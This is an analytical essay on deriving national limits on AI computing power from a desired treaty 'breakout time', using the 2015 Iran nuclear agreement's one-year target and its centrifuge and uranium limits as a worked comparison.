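# Setting national limits on AI computing power to guarantee a minimum breakout time

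## What breakout time is and how a limit can be derived from it

To train the most capable AI systems, developers run a program that adjusts billions or trillions of numerical parameters. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised processors called AI chips. The chips are expensive, and their supply chain depends on fewer than 20 fabrication plants, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). That makes chips easier to control than software, which anyone can copy, so several proposals for an international agreement on dangerous AI begin with chips.

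An agreement to limit AI computing power has to account for a party that stops complying. A *breakout* is a state's decision to break the agreement's limits and build the forbidden capability as fast as it can. For example, a government might expel the inspectors from its data centres and use every chip there for one forbidden training run. *Breakout time* is the time from the decision to the finished capability, which would be four months if the forbidden model took four months to complete. It depends on what the state already has when it starts.

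The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former official of the US National Nuclear Security Administration defines it as the time a country would take to produce enough nuclear material for its first weapon, not counting the time to design and assemble the bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies the idea to AI, defining breakout time as the time an actor would take to carry out particular prohibited AI activities.

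A *warning period* is the minimum breakout time that the parties want their limits to guarantee. Its length is a political choice, whereas a country's actual breakout time depends on its holdings. American negotiators, for instance, had instructions to seek a year of breakout time in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

### The quantities in the calculation

"Compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of calculation that goes into a model, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. Hardware is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second, and calculation is measured in FLOP, the total number of operations. *Training compute* is the total FLOP used to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took around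 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 trillion trillion operations.

What counts toward that total depends partly on how the rule is written. The essay Keep the Future Human includes data preparation and fine-tuning (further training on top of the main run). A narrower definition would let a developer shift work into uncounted steps.

The key figure for a breakout is *endpoint compute*, the FLOP needed to train the model whose completion counts as success. Nobody knows this figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states that no one can name the scale of training at which particularly dangerous capabilities appear. The examples below use GPT-4's training compute as a stand-in. GPT-4 is too old to be the target of a treaty, but its figure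 is familiar and the arithmetic works the same way for any other.

Chips differ in speed, so an agreement needs a common unit. One *H100-equivalent* (H100e) is hardware with the processing performance of a single Nvidia H100, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The unit doesn't account for memory and networking, which also affect training, but Scher and colleagues accept this because they think raw speed matters more. A state's *national compute stock* is the total, in H100e, of all AI chips on its territory or under its control.

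No training run gets the full rated speed out of its chips, because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. *Utilisation* is the share of the rated speed that a run achieves. At 50% utilisation, the value Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate the cost of training runs, an H100 delivers about 495 trillion FLOP/s.

A *cluster* is a group of chips connected closely enough to train one model together, such as several thousand chips in one hall on a fast internal network. The boundary of a cluster is not always clear. Scher and Thiergart report that Google trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across more than one data centre, so for that training the separate buildings worked as one cluster.

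Two more quantities, *stored weights* and *algorithmic progress*, can shorten a breakout without additional chips. Stored weights are the model parameters that a developer saves when training ends. Whoever holds them can run the model or train it further without repeating the original work. If a state already has a model trained with three quarters of the endpoint compute and can build on it without loss, a quarter of the computation and a quarter of the time remain. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the compute needed falls roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required about 1,000 in 2024.

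### From a stock to a time, and back again

An analyst who wants to know how long a country would need divides the work by the speed at which the country can do it:

breakout time = endpoint compute ÷ (number of H100e × speed of one H100 × utilisation)

At 50% utilisation, one H100e would take about 468,000 days to reach the stand-in endpoint of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand would take about 47 days.

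A negotiator has the same equation and a different unknown. The parties have already settled the time, so the number of chips is what they solve for:

number of H100e = endpoint compute ÷ (warning period × speed of one H100 × utilisation)

For a warning period of one year, the *ceiling*, or the largest holding the agreement permits, is about 1,280 H100e. The table gives a few pairs of warning periods and ceilings. An analyst starts from the left-hand column and a negotiator from the right. Ceilings can also apply to the size of a cluster or to stored weights.

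| National compute stock (H100e) | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 1,280 | 1 year |
| 5,000 | 94 days |
| 10,000 | 47 days |
| 100,000 | under 5 days |

*Illustration only: endpoint compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50% utilisation, every chip on one run, no stored weights.*

Solving for the chip limit instead of the breakout time takes only simple algebra, but a treaty has to set the limit as a single number, even when the endpoint is uncertain. An analyst who is unsure whether the endpoint is 2 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP can report a range of breakout times, in this case 47 to 468 days for a stock of 10,000 H100e. If negotiators set the limit at 12,800 H100e based on the higher estimate and the lower one is right, the breakout time is about five weeks instead of the year they intended. If they use the lower estimate and the higher one is right, each country gives up nine tenths of the chips it could safely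 have kept.

The limit on each input also depends on the others. The *Defense One* interview describes the Iranian calculation as a set of sliders for the amount of uranium, its level of enrichment, and the number and type of centrifuges. If one goes up, another has to come down to keep the breakout time the same. The same is true of chips and stored model weights, so a country that keeps a strong model on file can be allowed fewer chips for the same breakout time.

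### Limits on runs, on clusters and on national stocks

Many proposals limit individual training runs, and most do not cap the total compute a country holds. The draft MIRI treaty from Scher and colleagues forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, would ban developing AI systems above a threshold, though its title might suggest a cap on hardware. The Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would bar members from using state-of-the-art chips for excessively risky runs. An agreement can also cap the size of clusters, and the MIRI draft allows no more than 16 H100e together outside monitored facilities. A ceiling on the national compute stock would cover all of a country's compute, regardless of where it is or how it is used.

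Scher and Thiergart use the example of a country with 100,000 H100e spread over 20 data centres of 5,000 each, which illustrates how these differ in a breakout.

If the country were under a run limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, its chips, working together, could finish the largest permitted run in under six hours. If the government then repudiated the agreement, the same chips could complete the stand-in endpoint in under five days. Because a run limit governs only how hardware is used, it restrains a state that follows rules or fears discovery, but adds no breakout time once the state does neither.

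Training one model across distant sites could undermine a cluster limit, which looks sturdier because somebody has to lay cable or move machines to get around it. If the largest cluster allowed is 5,000 H100e, the table gives 94 days for a run on one cluster, but the state has 20 of them. Developers are learning to train across distant sites, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to become workable for governments. They suggest that a state could easily afford even a 30% cost penalty. If that penalty is applied to the chip time, a run across all 20 clusters takes about six days.

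Their expectation rests on small-scale research and on Google's practice with a few sites, so the penalty for using 20 sites could be much higher. The conclusion still holds fairly well, because a threefold penalty would mean a breakout time of about two weeks, and the penalty would have to reach twentyfold before the cluster limit gave the full 94 days. A state that no longer cares about being seen could also move the chips into one building by lorry, which would take some weeks.

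Run and cluster limits can still help against covert cheating. Scher and colleagues want unmonitored clusters to be small so that an illegal run on hidden hardware would be impracticably slow. That is a sensible aim, but it is different from guaranteeing time after an open breach.

Only a ceiling on the national compute stock limits what the state can do at that point. The ceiling is calculated for the worst case, in which the state uses every chip for a single forbidden run, so rewiring or moving the chips cannot make breakout faster than calculated. Nuclear breakout estimates also assume that the country uses all the material and equipment available.

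The bound is accurate only if the count is complete. Inspectors would have to include chips in military facilities and chips abroad that the state controls, as well as gaming processors if engineers learn to pool them for training. Counting buildings would not be enough, because a government could probably hide a site with 5,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a site draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. They recommend tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards.

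A state could also add chips after the breakout begins. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough delays for AI companies: about half a year for a large purchase of chips, one to two years to build a data centre costing around $3 billion, and two years for a significant upgrade of a chip factory. Over a few months, a state's computing power would therefore depend almost entirely on the chips it already had. Over a year, those chips would still matter most, though deliveries in the second half could help. These delays are for firms with willing suppliers. Foreign sellers might cut off a state in breakout, while a state with its own working chip factories would get new chips from the first week. The longer the warning period, the less a ceiling on chips can do without some limit on chip production.

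### How far the idea has got

No limit of this kind is in force, and there seems to be no published proposal for one. A search of arXiv and the open web on 4 December 2026 found no scheme for deriving a full national limit from a warning period. The search was small, excluded news archives, and could not have found unpublished government studies.

Parts of this idea have been around for a while. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart asked whether monitoring should begin at data centres of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100e, and judged that the available information was not enough to decide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from May 2025, lists "compute breakout time" among its open problems and includes the question of how long a state would need to build covert data centres from various starting points.

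The MIRI draft followed in November 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that keeping existing chips might leave breakout time too short, and estimate that a country starting with neither chips nor a supply chain might need a decade or more. They would still keep the chips, relying on verification and the will to enforce, because they want people to go on using today's AI. The main text of their proposal does not work out breakout times for the options in between, where a country keeps only some of its chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for a US–Chinese deal, also relies on declared chips and audited data centres.

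The closest and newest work, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits until both sides have complied for two years, it needs only 5.74 months, because installed compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Gan takes that growth as given and solves for the amount of monitoring that would still deter cheating. In the worked example, after month 18.9, enough monitoring costs more than the two countries gain from the deal. The inputs are illustrative, and the endpoint is the leader's frozen level, which need not be dangerous.

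Gan sets no chip ceiling, but the model gives a reason to want one. In its equations, the follower's catch-up time shrinks during a compliant pause only because the follower's research capacity grows, and that growth comes from compute. If compute stays flat, the time available stays the same as on the first day. Without a ceiling, the parties have to add monitoring every year to keep the agreement as safe as it was when they signed it.

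## How the Iran deal turned one year into limits

American negotiators sought a year of breakout time because they thought it would leave time to detect a violation and respond. But a government can only comply with limits on what it owns and does, not with a length of time, so the July 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, restricts machines, uranium and research. The agreement "does not explicitly mandate such a timeline", according to an older edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*.

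### What Iran could keep

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and nuclear weapons typically need about 90%. Iran enriches uranium, or raises this share, with gas centrifuges, which spin to separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers connect them in *cascades* of around 170. They measure enrichment effort in *separative work units* (SWU), which account for both the amount of material and how much its uranium-235 share must rise. They rate a centrifuge by the SWU it delivers in a year.

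Before the deal, Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed, of which about 18,500 were first-generation IR-1s and 1,000 were the more powerful IR-2m. According to *3. Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, these machines and Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium gave Iran a breakout time of two to three months.

The deal cut the installed machines to 6,104, all of them IR-1s. For ten years Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of these, at its Natanz plant. The other 1,044 stayed at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, where the deal banned uranium enrichment for 15 years. The surplus machines, including the IR-2ms, went into storage at Natanz, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored them. Iran could build new IR-1s only when its stock of spares fell below 500.

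For 15 years Iran could also hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges, and its enrichment could not exceed 3.67%. It had nearly 12 tons of low-enriched uranium in various forms and had to dilute or sell almost all of it.

The cap on the level of enrichment matters as much as the cap on weight, because most of the enrichment work comes early. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Centrifuges must remove about 965 of the other atoms to reach 20%, then only about 27 more to reach 90%. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of the total effort, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

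### From 5,060 machines to a year

The calculation has the same form as the one for chips, with separative work in place of FLOP:

breakout time = SWU for one weapon ÷ (number of machines × SWU per machine per year)

Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, estimates in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015) that producing one weapon's worth of material from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. He reports that Iran's IR-1 centrifuges had averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At 1 SWU each, 5,060 machines would need just under 12 months, compared with almost 16 months at 0.75.

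Iran would not have started from natural uranium, though, because it could keep 300 kg of enriched gas. Sharp's *Coming Up Short* uses a deliberately simple model in which each kilogram of uranium at 3.67% represents about 4.7 SWU of work already done. The permitted gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, so it would save roughly 950 SWU, or almost a fifth of the total work. The rest would take 9.6 months at the higher machine rating and 12.8 at the lower one. Heinonen's figures imply a smaller saving. For 6,500 machines, he gives about nine months from natural uranium, and seven to eight if Iran also had 500 kg of enriched gas.

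At the higher rating, the calculated breakout time is less than a year, and practical delays have to make up the difference. Iran had arranged its cascades to make reactor fuel, so they were poorly suited to producing weapons-grade material. In Sharp's model, Iran reinstalls two cascades of old IR-1s a month after the breakout begins. It takes seven months to accumulate about 1,000 kg of uranium at 3.67% and almost two more to enrich that to 90%. Sharp then adds time for rearranging the cascades, "with some hand-waving", to get closer to a year. This allowance accounts for up to a quarter of the guaranteed year.

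The same calculation shows how negotiators could trade one limit against another. Each row of the table gives the same breakout time as the actual limits, 9.6 months, not counting any delay for rearranging cascades.

| Enriched gas at 3.67% | SWU per machine per year | Machines permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | about 6,250 |
| 300 kg (the deal) | 1 | 5,060 |
| 600 kg | 1 | about 3,870 |
| 300 kg | 4 | about 1,265 |

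*Illustration only: 5,000 SWU for one weapon, 4.7 SWU of finished work per kilogram of uranium at 3.67%.*

Allowing an extra 300 kg of gas therefore means allowing about 1,190 fewer machines. If Iran had insisted on keeping several tons, no reasonable number of centrifuges would have been low enough to keep the breakout time at one year. By Heinonen's figures for early 2015, the 9,000 machines then running gave a breakout time of six to seven months starting from natural uranium, but only three months with the stock Iran had.

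### Whether the year was really a year

Outside analysts arrived at seven or eight months instead of twelve, and they did so in two unrelated ways.

Heinonen and Simon Henderson doubted the IR-1's rating in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. They report that American officials assumed 0.9 to 1 SWU a year and Iranian officials 0.66. But the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said in August 2014 that the machines yielded a little under 2. Heinonen and Henderson presume that he was counting the weight of the gas rather than of the uranium in it, which brings his figure down to about 1.3. With that rating and the permitted stock, the calculation above gives a breakout time of 7.4 months, close to their own estimate.

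This is not strong evidence, because it depends on one public remark and a guess about its units, while the IAEA data that Heinonen and Henderson cite show IR-1s only occasionally reaching 1 SWU or slightly more. The US figure also had some firmer support, since the US government had its own cascade of IR-1s for testing such assumptions, according to a 2015 *New York Times* report cited by the Arms Control Association.

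The other challenge concerns which stored centrifuges Iran would reinstall. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard (2020) used a calculator that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, had built from computer simulations of Iranian cascades. For January 2016, when the limits took effect, it gives a breakout time of 12.4 months if Iran reinstalls only IR-1s, as the US Department of Energy assumed. Breakout time drops to seven or eight months if Iran also reinstalls the 1,000 IR-2ms, which Albright and Burkhard think would take three months.

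A thousand IR-2m machines can matter this much because each has far more enrichment capacity than an IR-1. The IR-2m had achieved about 3.7 SWU a year in working cascades, so the stored machines could add about 3,700 SWU a year to the maximum of 5,060 from Iran's permitted IR-1s.

The critics have the stronger argument here. A government racing to build a bomb would have little reason to leave its best centrifuges in storage, and Iran reinstalled a cascade of IR-2ms in 2019, early in its breaches of the deal. Inspectors would probably have noticed at once if the machines left storage, which would have given other countries earlier warning but would not have made the breakout take longer. To guarantee twelve months in the worst case, the negotiators would have had to include the stored IR-2ms in the breakout calculation or have them destroyed.

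Iran's actual breakout time could have been shorter or longer than estimated. A skilled designer might need less than the standard 25 kg of material for a bomb. But Iran had never made weapons-grade uranium, and the Belfer Center's guide points out that unexpected technical problems would leave it unable to count on any precise date.

### What better centrifuges do to the limit

A cap on the number of centrifuges limits enrichment capacity only if they aren't replaced with more powerful ones. Heinonen and Henderson estimate that an IR-2m centrifuge produces 3 to 5 SWU a year. If Iran had replaced its 5,060 IR-1s with the same number of IR-2ms, it could have produced enough material for a weapon from natural uranium in two and a half to four months.

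The negotiators dealt with this by restricting research. Iran had to dismantle its 164-machine test cascades of IR-2ms and IR-4s, two similar models. It could keep testing its most advanced designs, the IR-6 and IR-8, but only in small groups, which could grow to about 30 machines after eight and a half years. It could not keep any uranium enriched in the tests. From the end of the eighth year, it could make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors until year ten. Under these rules, Iranian engineers could learn how single machines behaved but could not practice running full cascades.

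The limits were due to loosen after year ten, on a schedule set out in a confidential plan that Iran submitted to the IAEA. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) reproduces the plan's text. In years 11 to 13, Iran would replace its IR-1 centrifuges with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s, depending on the performance the IAEA measured. Iran could have 3,500 if each machine achieved 3.6 SWU or less, falling to 2,500 if each achieved 5 SWU or more. The parties would adjust the number every eight months based on new measurements.

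This rule limits capacity by limiting the number of machines, and it works over most of its range. At 3.6 SWU a year per machine, 3,500 machines produce about 12,500 SWU a year, as do 2,500 machines at 5 SWU. The rule fails above 5 SWU because the permitted number of machines stops falling. If Iran's engineers had raised the output to 6 SWU per machine, the same 2,500 machines would have produced 15,000 SWU a year. Before the deal was complete, Heinonen and Henderson had proposed a simpler rule, which capped Iran's total installed capacity at 5,000 SWU a year regardless of the machines.

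The institute also estimated breakout time under the plan. It added one full cascade of IR-6s (975 SWU) and one of IR-8s (1,092 SWU) to the 12,500 SWU, for a total of 14,567 SWU, about three times what Iran's IR-1s could deliver in 2016. Dividing the official twelve months by three gives a breakout time of four months at the end of year 13, in January 2029. The institute admits that this simple scaling may underestimate the time, and in 2015 it had estimated six months. It also left out stored machines, and counting them would shorten the estimate.

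The plan's text lets Iran's overall capacity grow steadily from the level of 5,060 IR-1s. This contradicts the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, an explanation of breakout calculations, which states that limits on advanced machines in years 11 to 13 would keep that capacity the same. If the assumption about stored machines holds, the deal's supporters could fairly claim a year of breakout time for the first decade, but the parties had agreed from the start to let it shrink afterward.

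### After the United States left

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the US Director of National Intelligence still put its breakout time at about twelve months. Iran then began to exceed the limits one by one. By late February 2020 it had about 1,500 kg of enriched gas, and Albright and Burkhard estimated its breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6.

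In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60% with a cascade of IR-6 centrifuges, according to CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*. Going from 60% to weapons grade takes very little further work. A State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran's breakout time might be as little as one week. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week".

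Iran could have diluted the uranium and dismantled the machines, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned. State Department officials concluded that even a full return to the 2015 limits would no longer restore a one-year breakout time. Sharp and Nate Swanson judge in Foreign Affairs that Iran's best centrifuges in June 2025 were roughly six times as efficient as those of 2015. Iran had also learned to install them faster.

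Sharp models a case in which the 2015 limits stay in place, but after breaking out Iran installs six cascades a month instead of two, with machines rated at 6 SWU. Breakout time falls to four or five months. Even if Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, he estimates that breakout would take only six or seven months, because Iran would bring new machines into service so quickly. Those are the strictest possible limits on centrifuges and uranium, so such limits alone could not restore the one-year breakout time. These estimates assume that Iran has the machines in stock or can build them at that pace, and Sharp acknowledges that nobody outside the country knows whether it can.

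The current situation is even harder to assess. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging the three known to be operating, and began attacking the country again in February 2026. A preliminary US–Iranian agreement in June 2026 started 60 days of talks, but by the end of July the *Iran Baseline Report* (2026) from JINSA, an American advocacy group, described the deal as defunct. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

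American intelligence agencies estimate that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from three to six months before the June 2025 strikes, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* (2026). This estimate covers both producing the material and building the bomb, while breakout time in the 2015 deal covered only the material, so it does not show that the bombing restored the deal's twelve months. Iran's breakout time now would depend on whether it can retrieve its 60% enriched uranium and has any working cascades to enrich it further. Inspectors cannot currently determine either.

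### Material is not a weapon

The Arms Control Association objects that a country with enough weapons-grade gas for one bomb does not yet have a weapon. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble it with explosives and detonators, and fit the result to a missile. Former US officials have estimated that these steps would take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 put the time at six months for the material and two years for the bomb. The association also doubts that any government would accept the consequences of breaking out for a single untested device, and producing material for several would take longer.

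The association fears that a short breakout estimate creates false urgency and could be used to argue for military strikes. It adds that the estimate measures what a country can do, not what it intends to do. For instance, Iran's breakout time fell sharply in 2019 and 2020, but the State Department found no sign that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

Albright and Burkhard accept that building a weapon could take substantial extra time, but they argue that the work would probably happen at secret sites, where other countries might not detect it until Iran tested a device. They add that some of it may have been under way for years. Enrichment needs large plants that inspectors can watch, so it is the last stage at which outsiders can reliably intervene. The Arms Control Association agrees that the later steps are easier to hide.

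Albright and Burkhard's reply is a good reason to put the limits on enrichment, but the objection is a good reason not to describe breakout time as the time to a bomb. Both sides recognise that the measure also covers only the plants Iran has declared, so a ceiling on declared machines gives no warning of a secret plant. Albright and Burkhard estimated a breakout time of 3.1 months for a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2ms, fed with low-enriched uranium made elsewhere. They note that nobody outside Iran knows how many IR-2ms it built.

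### Where chips differ from centrifuges

The amount of work required is much more certain for uranium than for AI. Physics fixes the separative work needed to produce a given quantity of weapons-grade material. Designers may need somewhat more or less material, but the 5,000 SWU of 2015 will still be about 5,000 SWU in 2035. The argument over Iran was almost entirely about how fast Iran could do the work. Endpoint compute is unknown, and if it falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart use, a chip limit that gave twelve months of breakout time would give four a year later, even if no chips were added. Under the Iranian plan, a drop of that size was to take three years and thousands of new machines.

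Chips are easier to measure than centrifuges. The IAEA had to infer the output of an IR-1 centrifuge from years of plant records, whereas chipmakers publish the rated speed of their chips. A ceiling in H100-equivalents also automatically accounts for a state replacing old chips with better ones, which the Iranian plan needed a special formula to do. The speed a state would achieve in practice is uncertain, but assuming 50% utilisation can understate it by a factor of two at most, about the same as the spread between the lowest and highest ratings for the IR-1.

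Repurposing an AI cluster would take much less time than repurposing centrifuges. Part of Iran's one-year breakout time came from the need to reconnect cascades that its engineers had built for reactor fuel. A cluster that trains permitted models can train a forbidden one with different software, so negotiators could not count on months of delay from this step. Most countries would find it harder to add AI chips than Iran would to add centrifuges, because Iran makes its own centrifuges and few states make their own advanced chips.

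AI also has no close equivalent to the step of turning nuclear material into a weapon. A developer may want to tune and test a model further after training, but the chips that trained it can run it immediately. Once Iran had enough uranium for a bomb, its opponents might have had another year before it built one. The parties to a chip agreement should assume they would have almost no extra time. A state can also copy a finished model with almost no effort, whereas a second bomb needs another 25 kg of uranium.

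Limits on enrichment and limits on chips both restrict civilian use, but a shortage of computing power would be harder to make up from abroad. Heinonen and Henderson calculate that fuelling one large power reactor takes 120,000 SWU a year, nearly 24 times what Iran's permitted machines could deliver. A plant of that size could do the enrichment for a bomb in about two weeks. The 2015 limits therefore ruled out an enrichment industry that could fuel even one such reactor, which was tolerable because Iran could buy reactor fuel abroad. A country under a tight chip ceiling might likewise rent computing power from its neighbours, but not if they had all accepted the same ceiling. Iran also accepted limits that the six governments it negotiated with, five of them nuclear-armed, did not place on themselves. In an agreement on frontier AI, the countries with the most chips would have to limit their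 own.

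## Choosing the warning period

A warning period is long enough if the other parties can stop a breakout before it succeeds. They have to notice the violation, make sure it is real, agree on what to do, and then do it. One way to choose the period is to estimate how long each step would take and add the results:

warning period = detection + confirmation + political decision + effective response + margin

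Detection runs from the start of the breakout until an inspector or another government sees the first sign of it. Confirmation is the time analysts need to rule out innocent explanations, such as a faulty sensor. The decision step ends when governments choose a response. The response step lasts until the forbidden work has stopped, so announcing sanctions does not end it. The margin covers errors in the other four estimates and in the breakout calculation.

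| Step | Base case | Faster detection | Slower diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Confirmation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Political decision | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Effective response | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Margin | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Warning period | 12 | 10 | 15 |

*Illustration only, with invented durations in months.*

In the base case, inspectors visit every data centre once every three months, so a state that starts cheating just after a visit has three months until the next one. Monthly visits would cut the maximum detection time to one month and the warning period to ten. Because the permitted stock of chips is inversely proportional to the warning period, each country could then keep a fifth more chips. If governments need five months to decide instead of two, the warning period grows to 15 months and each country has to give up a fifth of its chips.

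Slow diplomacy does more harm if the parties discover it only after signing. Suppose the treaty guarantees 12 months and the decision takes five months. The four steps then add up to 13 months, so even with the whole margin used up, the response takes effect a month after the state finishes its forbidden model.

The base case also assumes that inspectors never miss a violation. If each visit has a 50% chance of revealing a violation, inspectors need four visits, or a year, for a better than 90% chance of finding it. The parties therefore have to agree on an acceptable probability of detection before they can estimate how long detection takes.

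Adding the stages together can also overstate the total. Military planners can prepare a strike while analysts are still checking the evidence, and a treaty can specify the response in advance, which leaves ministers less to decide. If a government openly expels the inspectors, detection and confirmation take almost no time, and the base case falls from 12 months to seven.

### Why the Iran negotiators wanted a year

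American officials explained the one-year target in similar terms. John Kerry, then Secretary of State, said in October 2014 that at least a year would give the United States the opportunity to respond. The Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One-Year Breakout Really Mean?* describes an assumed sequence in which other countries detect the violation, impose new sanctions and, if those fail, take military action.

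The Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, traces the first prominent mention of the one-year target to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore. He had recently left the White House, where he coordinated policy on weapons of mass destruction. Samore said a year's notice would be "more than enough time to destroy the facility". He also described a year as a compromise the administration would settle for. None of the officials quoted by the Wisconsin Project said how many months each step would take, and the project concludes that the rationale for the target is "not clear".

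In March 2015, a reporter asked why the Americans had picked one year rather than nine or 15 months. According to PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), a column hostile to the talks, a senior official replied that they would have to check because the decision was so old. The official then said that the United States had reached the figure with a secret model and "very complicated calculations".

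A briefing the day after that answer suggests that governments used models to test proposals against a one-year target, although the answer itself suggests that a model produced the target. In the transcript, Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)* (2015), a reporter recalls the earlier official saying that the model estimated what it would take to extend breakout time to a year. A second official explains that each of the six governments negotiating with Iran used its own model to estimate the breakout time under a given proposal. Their results were "remarkably similar". If the negotiators loosened one limit for Iran, they had to tighten another to stay above their red line.

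Seven American national laboratories and two weapons plants contributed to the calculations behind the limits, and experts outside the negotiating team reviewed some of the proposals. All of that work took the one-year minimum as given, and the public record contains no comparable analysis of why it should be a year.

The evidence for bargaining is better. Drawing on Kerry's memoir, Beasley and Mehvar (2024) write in *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* that Iran at first resisted using breakout time at all. By the end of 2014, it had accepted that the United States would not agree to less than a year. The former official interviewed by Defense One says the American negotiators were also instructed to keep breakout time at a year for a decade or more.

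Domestic politics may also have favoured a round number. Kerry promised to extend breakout time from about two months to at least a year, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) predicted that this would be his main selling point with a sceptical Congress. Officials most likely chose the year as a political target, with a plausible but rough idea of how they would use the time.

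Whether a year was enough depended on the response. The Wisconsin Project cites Robert Goldston, a Princeton physicist, who called it "illusory" to expect new sanctions to change the Iranian leadership's mind within a year. If he and Samore are both right, a year was more than enough time for a military strike but too little for sanctions to work. The Wisconsin Project therefore argues that any one-year agreement depends on the threat of force, which some supporters of such an agreement did not acknowledge.

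Other critics looked at the earlier steps. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, an opinion article, argues that a year might not be enough because American officials would first have to validate any sign of cheating through a bureaucratic process. PJ Media adds what it calls "diplomatic breakout time", the time governments take to agree and act. It points out that North Korea had been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and was still building weapons almost nine years later.

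The North Korean example is weaker than it looks because North Korea already had a working device when the sanctions began, and other governments had no acceptable way to remove it. More time would not have helped them. A warning period is no help if the parties are unwilling to act, so before they give up chips to gain time, they should be confident that they would use it.

The International Crisis Group, which works on conflict prevention, argued that a shorter breakout time would not reduce the United States' ability to stop an Iranian rush to build a bomb. It considered a secret plant the greater danger. On that view, negotiators would have done better to spend their months on inspections elsewhere than on extending breakout time at known plants.

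### Nuclear inspection deadlines and the START test

The IAEA sets time limits more systematically. Its inspectors want to notice missing nuclear material before a state can turn it into parts for a bomb, so engineers estimate a *conversion time* for each kind of material, which is how long it takes to make finished metal components from it. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time.

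The conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The detection goals come from an older edition, where they apply to states that the agency has not concluded are free of undeclared nuclear material.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure or mixed compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
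| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals rest on engineering estimates much more than the one-year figure for Iran did, although someone evidently rounded them to convenient intervals. They also serve a narrower purpose, to set how often inspectors should visit. Each goal is at least as long as the longest estimated conversion time for its material. With plutonium metal, a state could finish the components about three weeks before the deadline for detecting the theft. Meeting the goals would therefore leave little or no time to respond, and a treaty that copied them as its warning period would cover only the time needed for detection.

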